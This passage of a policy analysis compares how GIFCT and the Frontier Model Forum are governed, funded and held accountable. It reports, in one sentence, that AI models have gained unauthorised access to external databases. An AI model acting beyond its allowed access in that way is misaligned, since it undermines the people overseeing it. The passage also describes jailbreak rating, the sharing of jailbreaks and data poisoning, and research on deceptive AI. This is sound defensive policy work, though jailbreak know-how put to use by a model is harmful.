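A GIFCT page dated January 2022 still lists X as one of four companies that govern the organization (GIFCT, 2022). The page must have been edited after July 2023, when Twitter became X, but it has not been updated since X left.

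The other founders had no good way to discipline X. Keeping it damaged GIFCT's reputation, but pushing it out would have lost GIFCT a source of hashes, a contact at a platform where footage of attacks spreads quickly, and possibly a large contribution. A regulator can fine a company and continue to regulate it, but a voluntary body like GIFCT, whoever sits on its board, has no hold over a company that leaves.

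GIFCT announced no penalty during the roughly two years when X's conduct worried its advisers, so outsiders have no reason to credit it with enforcing its standards. But that is not enough to conclude that the founders protected one another. Microsoft, Meta and YouTube may have pressed X in private, and X may have left for that reason.

The board has kept doing its most urgent job without X, one of GIFCT's founders. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists six Perpetrator Content Incidents, which the board has to approve, between 14 September and 21 October 2026, for events in Croatia, the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. However, X's moderators no longer receive the hashes as members.

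### The two elected seats

In 2021 BSR recommended that GIFCT expand its board beyond the four founders, and the advisory committee later gave similar advice. The board changed its bylaws in the summer of 2024, but the members did not elect anyone until late 2025. X left in the meantime, so three companies held all the votes for most of 2025.

The additional seats are called "at-large" seats. According to GIFCT's governance page, the membership elects general members to fill them each year. GIFCT also uses "general member" for companies below its top tier of contributors, so presumably any member that isn't a founder can stand for election.

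GIFCT (2026) counted 44 member companies in November 2026. Three founders have permanent seats and do not have to stand for election, while about 40 other members compete for two one-year seats. GIFCT does not explain on its governance page whether the founders vote in these elections, or whether a corporate group with several member platforms gets several votes. The advisory committee has noted that many members are subsidiaries, so the number of votes each group gets could affect the result.

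Nor does GIFCT explain there whether the elected companies have the same voting rights as the founders. If each of the five has one vote, their power depends on the majority that a decision requires:

| Votes needed | Can the three founders pass it alone? | Can Discord and Twitch block it together? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half (3 of 5) | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds (4 of 5) | No | Yes |
| All (5 of 5) | No | Yes, and so can any one company |

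Under simple majority voting, the three founders can outvote Discord and Twitch whenever the founders agree. When the founders are divided, Discord and Twitch can join one of them to outvote the other two, which gives the founders some reason to listen. That influence would be much weaker if the founders could abolish the elected seats by a simple majority, so the rule for changing the bylaws matters more than the rule for everyday business.

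The board is also smaller than the five to seven companies the committee had expected, since the governance page now allows at most five. The committee had expected the board to include a small platform, but neither elected company is small by the standards of GIFCT's members. Twitch belongs to Amazon, and Discord has well over 100 million users.

When it announced the result, GIFCT (2025) said the two companies would help the board reflect the diversity of its membership. They do broaden the range of services represented on the board. Twitch is a livestreaming site that the attackers in Halle and Buffalo both used, and Discord runs chat servers popular with people who play video games. But all five companies on the board are American, so it does not reflect the membership's geographic diversity.

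The chair has stayed with the founding companies. Microsoft held it in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026. GIFCT mentions no extra vote for the chair's company, but that company helps to organise the year's events. Microsoft co-hosted a forum in Singapore for governments, researchers and campaigners in 2024, and Meta co-hosted the annual meeting of members in 2026. Co-hosting probably gives a company some influence over who is invited and what they discuss, which can matter in a body that works largely by persuasion.

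### Who gets in

The board has more power over applicants than over members. Applicants often change their policies to qualify. In 2024, according to GIFCT, four platforms working towards membership published their first transparency reports, four made a public commitment to human rights and two improved their rules against terrorism. These numbers are small, but they are some of the clearest evidence that GIFCT changes what companies do. X's case suggests that the pressure weakens after a company joins.

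GIFCT has also taken over the job of coaching applicants, which Tech Against Terrorism and BSR used to do. According to GIFCT, its own Membership Advisory Program ran the whole process for the first time in 2025. By then Erin Saltman, its senior director for membership and programmes, was writing GIFCT's history with the executive director. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025) summarises their chapter.

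The advisory committee welcomed the new arrangement as more efficient and expected it to make admissions clearer. But GIFCT's staff now both coach applicants and help to assess them, and the staff answer to a board of companies that may compete with the applicant.

TikTok is the most obvious such competitor. People from TikTok took part in GIFCT's working groups in 2024, but the company did not become a member until 2025, eight years after the founders launched the forum. YouTube and Meta's Instagram compete with TikTok in short videos and the advertising that goes with them. The companies on the board therefore had a commercial interest in whether TikTok was admitted, a decision that was supposed to be about terrorism.

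The founders may have kept a rival out, but their conflict of interest does not prove it. They also had a plausible security concern, since members exchange sensitive information during attacks and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok may also have needed time to meet the criteria, and all three explanations fit the dates.

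The board could have removed much of the doubt by publishing its reasons, and the committee had asked it in 2023 to explain admissions better. The delay also affected people outside the companies, because TikTok could not apply for access to the hash database until it joined.

### Who pays

GIFCT's members contributed $3,207,500 in 2024, nearly all of its revenue. GIFCT suggests an amount to each company based on the company's revenue and divides members into two tiers. Leadership members give more than $750,000. General members give less, and their contributions were voluntary in 2024.

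GIFCT doesn't break the total down by company, but no more than four companies can have given over $750,000 in 2024, since five such contributions would exceed the total. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube were the only leadership members, they provided at least 70% of the money. If X was a fourth, the founders provided more than 93%, and the other 29 members gave about $200,000 at most.

These figures don't show whether X paid its share after Musk bought it. Revenue fell by about $495,000 in 2023, his first full year as owner. That is less than one leadership contribution, so X may have stopped paying while others gave more, or several companies may have cut back a little. The full tax returns should help, because they list the major donors.

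GIFCT gained six members in 2024, but its revenue fell by 2%. It cut its expenses by about $890,000, or 21%, which reduced its annual shortfall from about $924,000 in 2023 to about $98,000.

More than half of the saving came from grants to other organisations. According to Grantable, these fell by 51% to $489,000. GIFCT spent exactly that amount in 2024 on GNET, its research network at King's College London, so GNET probably received all the grant money.

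The cut fell on GNET, one of the few parts of GIFCT's budget that pay for public scrutiny of the companies. Of the 120 reports GNET published in 2024, 62 described extremists' attempts to exploit the platforms of GIFCT's members. The shortage of money is enough to explain the cut, and nothing suggests that a board member disliked the research. But researchers who rely on the companies' contributions can lose half their grant without anyone intending to silence them.

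The table shows how GIFCT spent its money in 2024, with shares of the total of $3.31 million.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for members | $1,118,000 | 33.8% |
| Administration and operations | $968,000 | 29.3% |
| GNET | $489,000 | 14.8% |
| Events with governments, researchers and campaigners | $367,000 | 11.1% |
| Incident response and the hash database | $184,000 | 5.6% |
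| Working groups | $120,000 | 3.6% |
| Fundraising | $61,000 | 1.8% |

GIFCT spends very little on the two activities for which it is best known, probably mainly because the companies do most of the work. Some of the staff time may also appear under support for members.

GIFCT therefore depends on the companies for more than money. A large charitable foundation could replace its whole annual revenue, so that the director no longer had to ask the board's companies for money, but it could not replace the companies' files, software and moderators. A richer and more independent GIFCT could publish more and commission audits, but it would still need the companies' cooperation to carry out those audits.

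GIFCT says it is working with the board to find other sources of money. It has not made this a priority, with $61,000 for fundraising, but a counter-terrorism body also has to be careful about which donors it accepts. Government money would revive the fear that officials were using GIFCT to get lawful speech removed.

### Who runs it from day to day

GIFCT has had two permanent executive directors, Nicholas Rasmussen and Naureen Chowdhury Fink. Fink succeeded Rasmussen in the summer of 2023, apparently as interim director at first, since the outdated page that lists X also gives her that title. She still led GIFCT in November 2026.

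Lucido Data shows the director's reported pay rising from $127,000 in 2023 to $276,000 in 2024. Most of the increase is probably because Fink started partway through 2023 and was paid for the full year in 2024.

The staff shape much of GIFCT's work. They drafted the strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, which the board adopted in mid-2024 after the advisory committee commented on it. They also run the working groups, advise applicants and organise GIFCT's side of the response to attacks. A Meta or Microsoft employee who attends a few board meetings a year will usually know less about these programmes than the staff do.

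Outsiders cannot tell how often the board rejects staff proposals. Minutes would show some rejections, but the board shares only summaries, and only with the advisory committee. The executive director may also avoid proposing things the companies would refuse, and even complete minutes would not show that.

In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Fink said the founders had established GIFCT "as an independent non-profit to support industry members". That fairly describes how it operates. A service organisation can reasonably take money and instructions from the companies it serves, but this arrangement is much less suitable for an organisation that governments and the public expect to judge those companies.

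The board also has a say in how outsiders take part. On 2 October 2026 GIFCT published "GIFCT to Evolve its Multi-Stakeholder Engagement Model", a post its staff wrote with the board. Governments, researchers and campaigners can comment on any new arrangement but cannot vote on it.

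## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and who runs it?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a director and a board on which each member company has one seat, and it regularly publishes technical guidance. Its founders promised an advisory committee when they announced the forum on 26 July 2023, but there is no sign that they ever appointed one. GIFCT also had no advisory committee for its first three years.

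### What the founders announced

The founding companies set out four aims in their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023): to advance research on AI safety, identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The FMF has since dropped the last aim and now concentrates on severe risks to public safety, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

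The founders defined frontier models as large models that can perform many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excluded every model already on the market, including their own. The current definition, on the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, is easier to apply. It covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely used for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in November 2026 therefore has to beat models that were already widely used in November 2025, but not newer ones. The FMF says it chose the broader wording to include more companies that could contribute.

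A company could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety and was willing to contribute to the forum's work. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, Harrison Dupré thought the required commitment was mostly unspecified and pointed out that Elon Musk's xAI was missing. She called the forum mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules. The founders had promised only best practices, not rules, so there was even less to enforce than she implied.

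### Which promises the companies kept

| Promise of July 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An executive board | Kept, under the name of operating board |
| An advisory board with varied backgrounds and perspectives | No evidence that it exists |
| A charter | The FMF has governing documents, but there is no evidence that it has published a charter |
| Consultation with civil society and governments on the forum's design | No evidence that it took place |
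| A public library of tests for frontier models | No evidence of a library, though the FMF has published guidance on testing and supported a fund that pays for new tests |
| Secure ways for companies and governments to share information | Members have a private channel, which does not include governments |

The FMF kept promising the advisory board for more than a year. When it named its first director in October 2023, Reuters (2023) reported that the board would follow "in the coming months", and the FMF's website still had almost the same phrase in May 2024. By September 2024 the FMF described a "global advisory board" that would include leaders from academia and civil society. It had removed that sentence from the page by September 2026, and its latest annual report does not mention such a board.

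In July 2023 the FMF's founders planned to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" on the forum's design. Ten months later its website gave the same timetable for consulting them, but on the forum's work instead of its design. By then the FMF already had a board, a director and member fees, so most of its design was settled.

The evidence about the charter comes from the FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the US tax data website Siviq has republished. The FMF reported that it had spent the year developing its governing documents and had added information about its governance to its website. As a Delaware corporation, it must also have filed a certificate of incorporation.

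Outsiders contribute to the FMF's technical work. External biosafety experts attend its working group on biology, and in late 2026 the FMF invited public comments on a draft method for rating cyber risks. But outsiders comment on particular documents, not on how the companies run the forum.

### Members and the board

Amazon and Meta had joined by the end of August 2024, and the FMF still had six members in June 2026. All six are American, and three of them, Microsoft, Meta and Google (through YouTube), also control the permanent seats on GIFCT's board.

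The FMF has made its admission criteria more specific since the launch. According to its membership page in June 2025, a company must:

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale
- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks
- have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a model's release
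- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties
- take part in the FMF's activities and help to pay for them for at least three years

A company with no published safety policy would fail these requirements. But a company that has never delayed a release could meet the third, which requires only a process that might lead to a delay. The page has no information on who checks the evidence or what happens if a member later abandons its commitments.

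Each voting member appoints one director, and there is only one class of voting member. Newcomers therefore get the same vote as founders, unlike at GIFCT. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists these directors:

| Company | Director | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of global AI and machine learning at Amazon Web Services |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
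| Google | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

At least four of the six people who oversee the FMF have policy or public affairs jobs, and none has the title of researcher. This makes sense for a body that deals with officials and writes guidance, but it means the FMF's overseers often also represent their companies to governments.

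The FMF reported five voting directors on its tax return, four of them "independent". That label could easily mislead readers, because a director counts as independent on this form mainly if the organisation does not pay them, so an OpenAI or Microsoft executive qualifies. The fifth was probably the executive director, whom the return lists as both a director and an officer. The annual report does not list him as a board member, so he may no longer have a vote.

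The executive director is Chris Meserole, who previously ran work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He started in October 2023 and had no staff until March 2024. The company directors each spent about an hour a week on the FMF in its first year and received no pay from it, so Meserole presumably did most of the work to set it up.

### Fees and spending

The FMF's members fund it through dues, which came to $2 million in the year to June 2024. It spent just over $1 million that year. Legal fees were $202,000, about a fifth of its spending, which is a lot for an organisation with hardly any staff. Some of that probably went on setting up the organisation, but rivals who want to exchange sensitive information also need careful legal advice.

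The FMF reported operating revenue of $3 million for the following year. Its funding and membership pages do not give the membership fee, but the totals fit an equal fee of $500,000, first from four members and then from six. In June 2024 the FMF was still owed exactly $500,000, which also fits. If the fees are equal, no company has more financial influence than another, whereas GIFCT's largest contributors provide most of its money. The FMF's revenue is close to GIFCT's but comes from far fewer companies, and losing one would probably cost the FMF a sixth of its income.

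In its first year the FMF kept minutes and had a conflict-of-interest policy, but it had no audited accounts or whistleblower protection policy. Both omissions are unsurprising in a new organisation with so few staff, and it may have dealt with them since.

### A trade association rather than a charity

The AI companies set up the FMF as a 501(c)(6) organisation, a legal form that GIFCT's founders had not chosen. This tax class includes chambers of commerce and other bodies "created for the improvement of business conditions", according to ProPublica's page on another member of the class, the *Association For Competitive Technology*. The table compares this status with GIFCT's.

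| | GIFCT | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| Tax class | 501(c)(3) charity, filing as a private foundation | 501(c)(6) business league |
| Purpose that the law requires | A public one, such as charity, education or science | The common interests of a line of business |
| Lobbying | A penalty tax on most of it | Allowed |
| Tax relief for the companies | Donations are deductible | Donations are not deductible, but dues usually count as a business expense |
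| Main disclosure | Names of large donors | Board's rules and policies, but not what each member pays |

The FMF is a business league, so it does not have to show that the public gains from its work. By contrast, a state attorney general can usually sue a charity's directors for using its money for anything but its public purpose. The FMF describes its work as providing public benefits, and its directors are free to put safety first, but the tax rules would also let them serve only the AI industry.

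The founders could perhaps have applied to make the FMF a charity. According to ProPublica's *American Forum* page, the purposes of a 501(c)(3) organisation include scientific work and "testing for public safety", which is close to some of what the FMF does. The founders have not explained why they chose a business league instead, but a business league has fewer restrictions and suits an organisation whose members all come from one industry.

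The biggest practical difference concerns lobbying. The FMF says it does not lobby, but this is its own policy, which its board could presumably change. In its first tax return, the FMF ticked a box for organisations that spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, which is consistent with spending nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum still tries to inform policy, and by September 2025 it had published four responses to US government consultations, including one on the government's AI Action Plan. American tax law defines lobbying mainly as attempts to influence legislation, so comments like these usually don't count.

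Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what antitrust and export-control law allows. This may be good advice, but the FMF runs one of those channels and its members would benefit from the legal clarity. When the forum launched, one interviewee told Confino (2023) that policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue industry influence.

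### What the FMF publishes

The Frontier Model Forum has workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and companies' safety frameworks. By March 2026 it had added one on nuclear risks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

Most of the Forum's output is short issue briefs and longer technical reports. The briefs on biology cover types of safety test, when a model's biological abilities call for more safeguards, and who should see the test results. The brief on test results proposes making some information public, sharing some only with trusted experts, and keeping some private. GIFCT faces much the same problem in deciding how much to reveal about its hashes.

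The technical reports explain how to test models for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors. They could help a developer write its first safety framework, but they are guidance, and following them is not an admission criterion.

In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) opened for comment what may be its most practical document, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It presents a common method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model past its safeguards. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

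Suppose one jailbreak takes an expert a week to find and gets a model to explain an old computer virus, while another lets anyone who pastes in a single sentence get working code for many kinds of attack. Both get past the safeguards, but the second is far more dangerous, and a company with a small security team should fix it first. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and will accept comments until 21 December 2026. Five members made statements of support. Meta did not, though this alone does not show that it disagreed.

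### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays researchers outside the member companies. In October 2023, Reuters reported initial commitments of more than $10 million, and the FMF now calls it a $12 million fund. The money came from the four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The FMF does not break the total down by donor, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from the companies.

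In the first round, 12 recipients shared $4 million for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In the second, in November 2025, 11 recipients shared more than $5.2 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The FMF says it has allocated more than $10 million in total, so it has presumably made other grants.

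One grant helped the research organisation SecureBio develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. A model that answers them well might help someone through the stage where laboratory work usually goes wrong. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. When the annual report came out, it was still waiting for a review of whether the prompts were safe to release.

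The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund at first. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the FMF took over. An organisation whose board consists of AI companies now manages grants for research that includes testing those companies' models. In its annual report, the FMF does not name the people who choose the recipients or explain how it handles conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that it has refused a grant to protect a member, and the Virology Capabilities Test could produce results that embarrass one. But Meridian's closure removed a separation between the member companies and the management of the grants, and the FMF has not said whether anything replaced it.

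### How members share information

All six members signed an information-sharing agreement, which the FMF announced on 28 March 2025. Before that, the FMF had helped alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published some jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement let members also exchange material that was not public.

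The FMF does not describe the procedure in detail, but its accounts suggest roughly these steps:

1. A company finds something in one of three categories: a vulnerability, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data; a threat, such as a group trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; or a capability of concern, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or to act autonomously.
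2. It checks that the matter is specific to frontier AI and bears on a serious risk to national security or public safety. An ordinary software bug or a politically biased answer would probably not qualify.
3. It decides whether to share the information, since the arrangement is voluntary.
4. If it does, other members receive the information in confidence, under rules meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.
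5. Each recipient decides what to do. One may test the jailbreak on its own models and add a safeguard, while another does nothing.

The FMF has a stronger case than GIFCT for keeping shared material secret, because a working jailbreak is useful to anyone who obtains it, while the hashes that GIFCT's members exchange are of little use to an attacker.

That does not explain why the FMF publishes so little about how members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information covered, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gives no number of exchanges, even an approximate one, and names no safeguard that changed as a result. The FMF could publish both without helping an attacker.

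The examples in the update were vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None involved a company warning its rivals that its own model had become dangerous. Companies may have given such warnings in private, but they have the least incentive to share this information, so sharing it would be the best evidence that the agreement works.

The text of the agreement is not public either. A commenter on an online forum wrote in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that they could not tell whether or how the members would enforce it. The commenter still thought the FMF could be valuable, because a company might share with other developers sensitive safety research that it would not publish.

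The founders promised information-sharing channels that included governments, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes a mandate that also covers civil society. So far only members take part. The FMF plans to try sharing with other companies first, starting with frontier AI developers, and to set up channels with governments "as needed". Many developers already report to the US government directly. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) said that clearer frameworks and legal protections were needed to encourage sharing among developers and with governments.

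### Sharing data on copied models

In April 2026, reports appeared that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the FMF to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher". Developers often distill their own models, but they call it adversarial when someone does it on a large scale against the provider's terms. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* estimated that a student might reach 80% to 90% of the teacher's performance with much less computing power.

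*Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, dates the announcement to 6 April. It says the companies shared detection methods and information about breaches of their terms, and that Chinese developers were the target. This evidence is second-hand, and by June the FMF's list of information-sharing updates did not include any such announcement. Meserole discussed the problem in his June testimony but did not say that members were exchanging data about it.

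He gave two safety reasons for acting. A copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if someone releases it openly, no company can cut off criminals who use it. Foreign governments could also use copied models against the United States. These are reasonable concerns, but the companies also lose business when a competitor sells a cheap imitation, so they would want to stop distillation even if it were safe.

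The 2025 agreement may not cover this. The FMF said at the time that the agreement was narrow and concerned national security and public safety. Large-scale copying might be a form of unauthorised access to a model, which counts as a threat under the agreement, but the FMF's published examples do not include copying.

Antitrust law is another difficulty, especially if the companies agreed on which customers to refuse. Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", so the members' lawyers are probably unsure what the law allows. If the companies share the names of suspected accounts, one company's false accusation could cut a customer off from several models at once, much as a mistaken hash can spread from one platform to another.

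## To whom does the Frontier Model Forum answer?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) answers mainly to its six member companies, whose employees fill its board and whose fees pay for its work. GIFCT's companies also control its board and funding, but they have given outsiders a standing committee and a right to a reply, and the FMF has given them neither.

The table applies the five questions about legitimacy to both bodies as they stood in late 2026.

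| | GIFCT | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Three founding companies and two others that members elect each year | Six member companies, with one board seat each |
| Which outsiders are heard? | A standing committee of civil society, governments and intergovernmental bodies; working groups | Experts whom the FMF invites; anyone who comments on a draft it opens to the public |
| Who can check? | The committee can ask for information; nobody outside has audited the hashes | Nobody outside has access to what members share |
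| What follows from a failure? | Criticism from the committee, which GIFCT need not publish; no known penalty for a member | Bad publicity; no known penalty for a member |
| What has it achieved? | A database of 2.4 million hashes, a procedure for attacks, and better policies at some applicants | Technical guidance, more than $10 million in research grants, and a private channel for warnings |

### Where the two bodies differ most

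New members of the FMF have the same vote as its founders, unlike at GIFCT. This matters mostly to the companies, because neither body gives outsiders a vote.

GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) differ most in how outsiders take part. GIFCT's committee has had little success when its advice would limit the companies' choices, but it meets on a schedule, elects its own chair and can send the board written complaints. Outsiders take part in the FMF by invitation. It has worked with biosafety experts and hosted a panel on safety frameworks alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A biologist at a working group meeting could tell the FMF that a proposed test is poor, but she would have no obvious occasion to ask why the promised advisory board never appeared.

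The FMF also gives outsiders less to check than GIFCT does. The financial page of its annual report gives total revenue for two years and the percentages it spent on programmes, administration and development, while GIFCT reports its spending in dollars under seven headings. The FMF's tax return fills some of the gap, but few people will look for it.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance is also private. In its February 2026 progress update, the FMF said it had used the information-sharing agreement to write guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, along with datasets for testing models. It plans to develop more resources that are too sensitive to publish. The secrecy is reasonable, because a collection of dangerous biology questions would be useful to people who want to cause harm. But it means that only the members can judge whether the guidance is good.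 The FMF could ask a government testing institute to review such material in confidence.

The FMF's achievements have one advantage over GIFCT's. Anyone can read and criticise the FMF's published reports, and outside researchers can use the virology test that its fund helped pay for, but outsiders can't inspect GIFCT's hashes in the same way.

The two bodies are most alike in that failure has very few consequences. American nuclear power companies have attached stronger consequences to it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes their industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The companies belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has close links to the industry's mutual insurer. If pressure from other companies fails, federal regulators can revoke a plant's licence. The paper also reports an argument that the constant threat of stricter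 regulation keeps the arrangement working.

Nuclear companies have a strong reason to police one another, because an accident at one plant damages them all. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. AI developers may come to see a disaster involving a rival's model the same way. But no insurer backs the FMF, and no regulator licenses its members. A company that left would lose access to the other members' warnings, but that loss probably wouldn't be enough to change a decision about a profitable model.

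### Testing the FMF's claims

In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) called itself an "industry non-profit". By September 2026 it called itself an "industry-supported non-profit", which sounds more distant from the companies, although they still supplied the whole board. In the same period the FMF deleted its promise of an advisory board and dropped the word "independent" from its aim of advancing research. Dropping "independent" may only be tidier wording, but it fits the facts better now that the FMF itself runs the AI Safety Fund.

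The FMF also says it is "committed to working collaboratively with stakeholders". It works with outside experts and has invited public comments on its jailbreak ratings. But this is consultation, which the FMF can start and stop as it likes.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) called its 2025 information-sharing agreement "narrowly scoped". About a year later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that three members use the FMF to detect copying of their models. If they are right, either the members read the agreement broadly or they used a separate arrangement that the FMF has not described.

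Finally, the FMF says its members must have "a track record of safety", but it does not explain what happens if a member's record gets worse. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have since gained unauthorised access to external databases. The FMF does not appear to have publicly reviewed any member's conduct over such an incident.

### Can anyone make it explain itself?

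No outsider appears to have a right to question the FMF, beyond the powers governments have over any organisation. Competition authorities can investigate agreements between its members, and the tax authority can examine its returns. Congress can ask its director to testify, as a House subcommittee did in June 2026. That hearing came closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because legislators could question the director in public and can pass laws if they dislike the answers. But Congress decides when to hold hearings, and a single hearing on a broad subject leaves little time for the FMF's own conduct.

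No published rule requires the FMF to reply publicly to criticism. Its board might still do so, and a serious reply to the comments on its jailbreak ratings would be a good start.

The FMF's governing documents may allow the board to suspend or expel a member, as trade association bylaws often do. The FMF does not appear to have published these documents, and it has not announced any penalty. All six companies that have joined were still members in June 2026. Expulsion would also carry legal risk, because a company that its five rivals expelled and cut off from security information could complain that they did it to weaken a competitor. The board would need clear rules and good evidence to defend itself, which is a strong reason to write the rules before a dispute starts.

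*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI developers, though it does not assess the FMF by name. It rates these commitments as failing on legitimacy, on accountability and on whether affected people can contest the developers' decisions. Its main criticism on accountability is that developers have no forum where they must justify those decisions. As an example, it notes that no accountability mechanism came into play when OpenAI in 2024 dissolved the team it had set up to work on controlling far more capable AI systems.

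OpenAI was already a member of the FMF, which required members to support safety research. The other companies could have asked it whether it still met that condition. Perhaps they did in private, and OpenAI may have had a good answer, since it could have moved the research to other teams. Outsiders can't know, because the FMF doesn't report on whether its members keep their commitments.

### Why the FMF might need less legitimacy than GIFCT

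A defender of the FMF can answer much of this by pointing out that it exercises little power over anyone. GIFCT's members label other people's videos and pictures, and a wrong label can spread to several platforms. The FMF publishes advice and funds research. It doesn't label anyone's speech or tell its members which models they may release.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their criteria for institutions that rule, and by their definition the FMF hardly does. If it publishes a bad report, researchers can explain what is wrong and developers can ignore it. But a teacher whose lecture is removed because it matches a hash in GIFCT's database can't even find out which company made the mistake. It seems fair to ask more of GIFCT, since it can do her more harm.

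Heavier demands could also discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that commercial pressure could lead AI developers into a race to the bottom on safety. He thought that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could reduce even catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies from cooperating. If the FMF also had to hold public hearings before it shared a new jailbreak, its members might stop sharing them.

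This defence works well for the published guidance and the research grants, but less well for the information-sharing, at least if members exchange the names of customers they suspect of copying models. That would be much closer to what GIFCT does, and the FMF would need a way for customers to appeal.

### How advice can become a legal benchmark

Lawmakers who know less than the companies about AI often refer to good practice and leave others to define it. The FMF's advice could then gain some legal force that its members never voted to give it.

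The clearest example is California's *SB 53*, which became law in 2025 and requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each framework must describe, among other things, how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a large developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

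Few companies are that big. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number at about five to eight, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five belong to the FMF, or their parent company does. A consensus within the FMF is therefore close to a consensus of the companies the law covers. The FMF has already used similar language, saying that its May 2025 brief on biological risks highlights "emerging industry consensus" on when a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

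The FMF's advice could become a benchmark in four steps:

1. The members agree on a practice, such as the point at which a model's knowledge of biology calls for extra safeguards.
2. The FMF publishes it as the industry's view.
3. Each member copies the practice into its own framework and cites the FMF to show that it follows the consensus.
4. California holds each company to its framework, and so to a standard that the companies wrote together.

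If the Forum's members set the threshold for extra safeguards too high, a model could give a would-be attacker substantial help before any of those safeguards applied. Every company could still comply with its framework, and the state would have trouble showing that any of them had fallen short. A regulator setting its own threshold might choose a lower one.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses best practices, but it does not name the FMF or make its advice binding. Companies can point to other standards, and a legislature can change the law. Turning voluntary commitments into law can also benefit the public, because a company can now face legal penalties for breaking a promise it could once have dropped quietly. Brookings described the law as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into concrete legal duties.

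Much depends on whether anyone checks that companies comply with California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues were more hopeful, describing the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check what they claim. But they also wrote that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, so they could share any weakness in California's approach.

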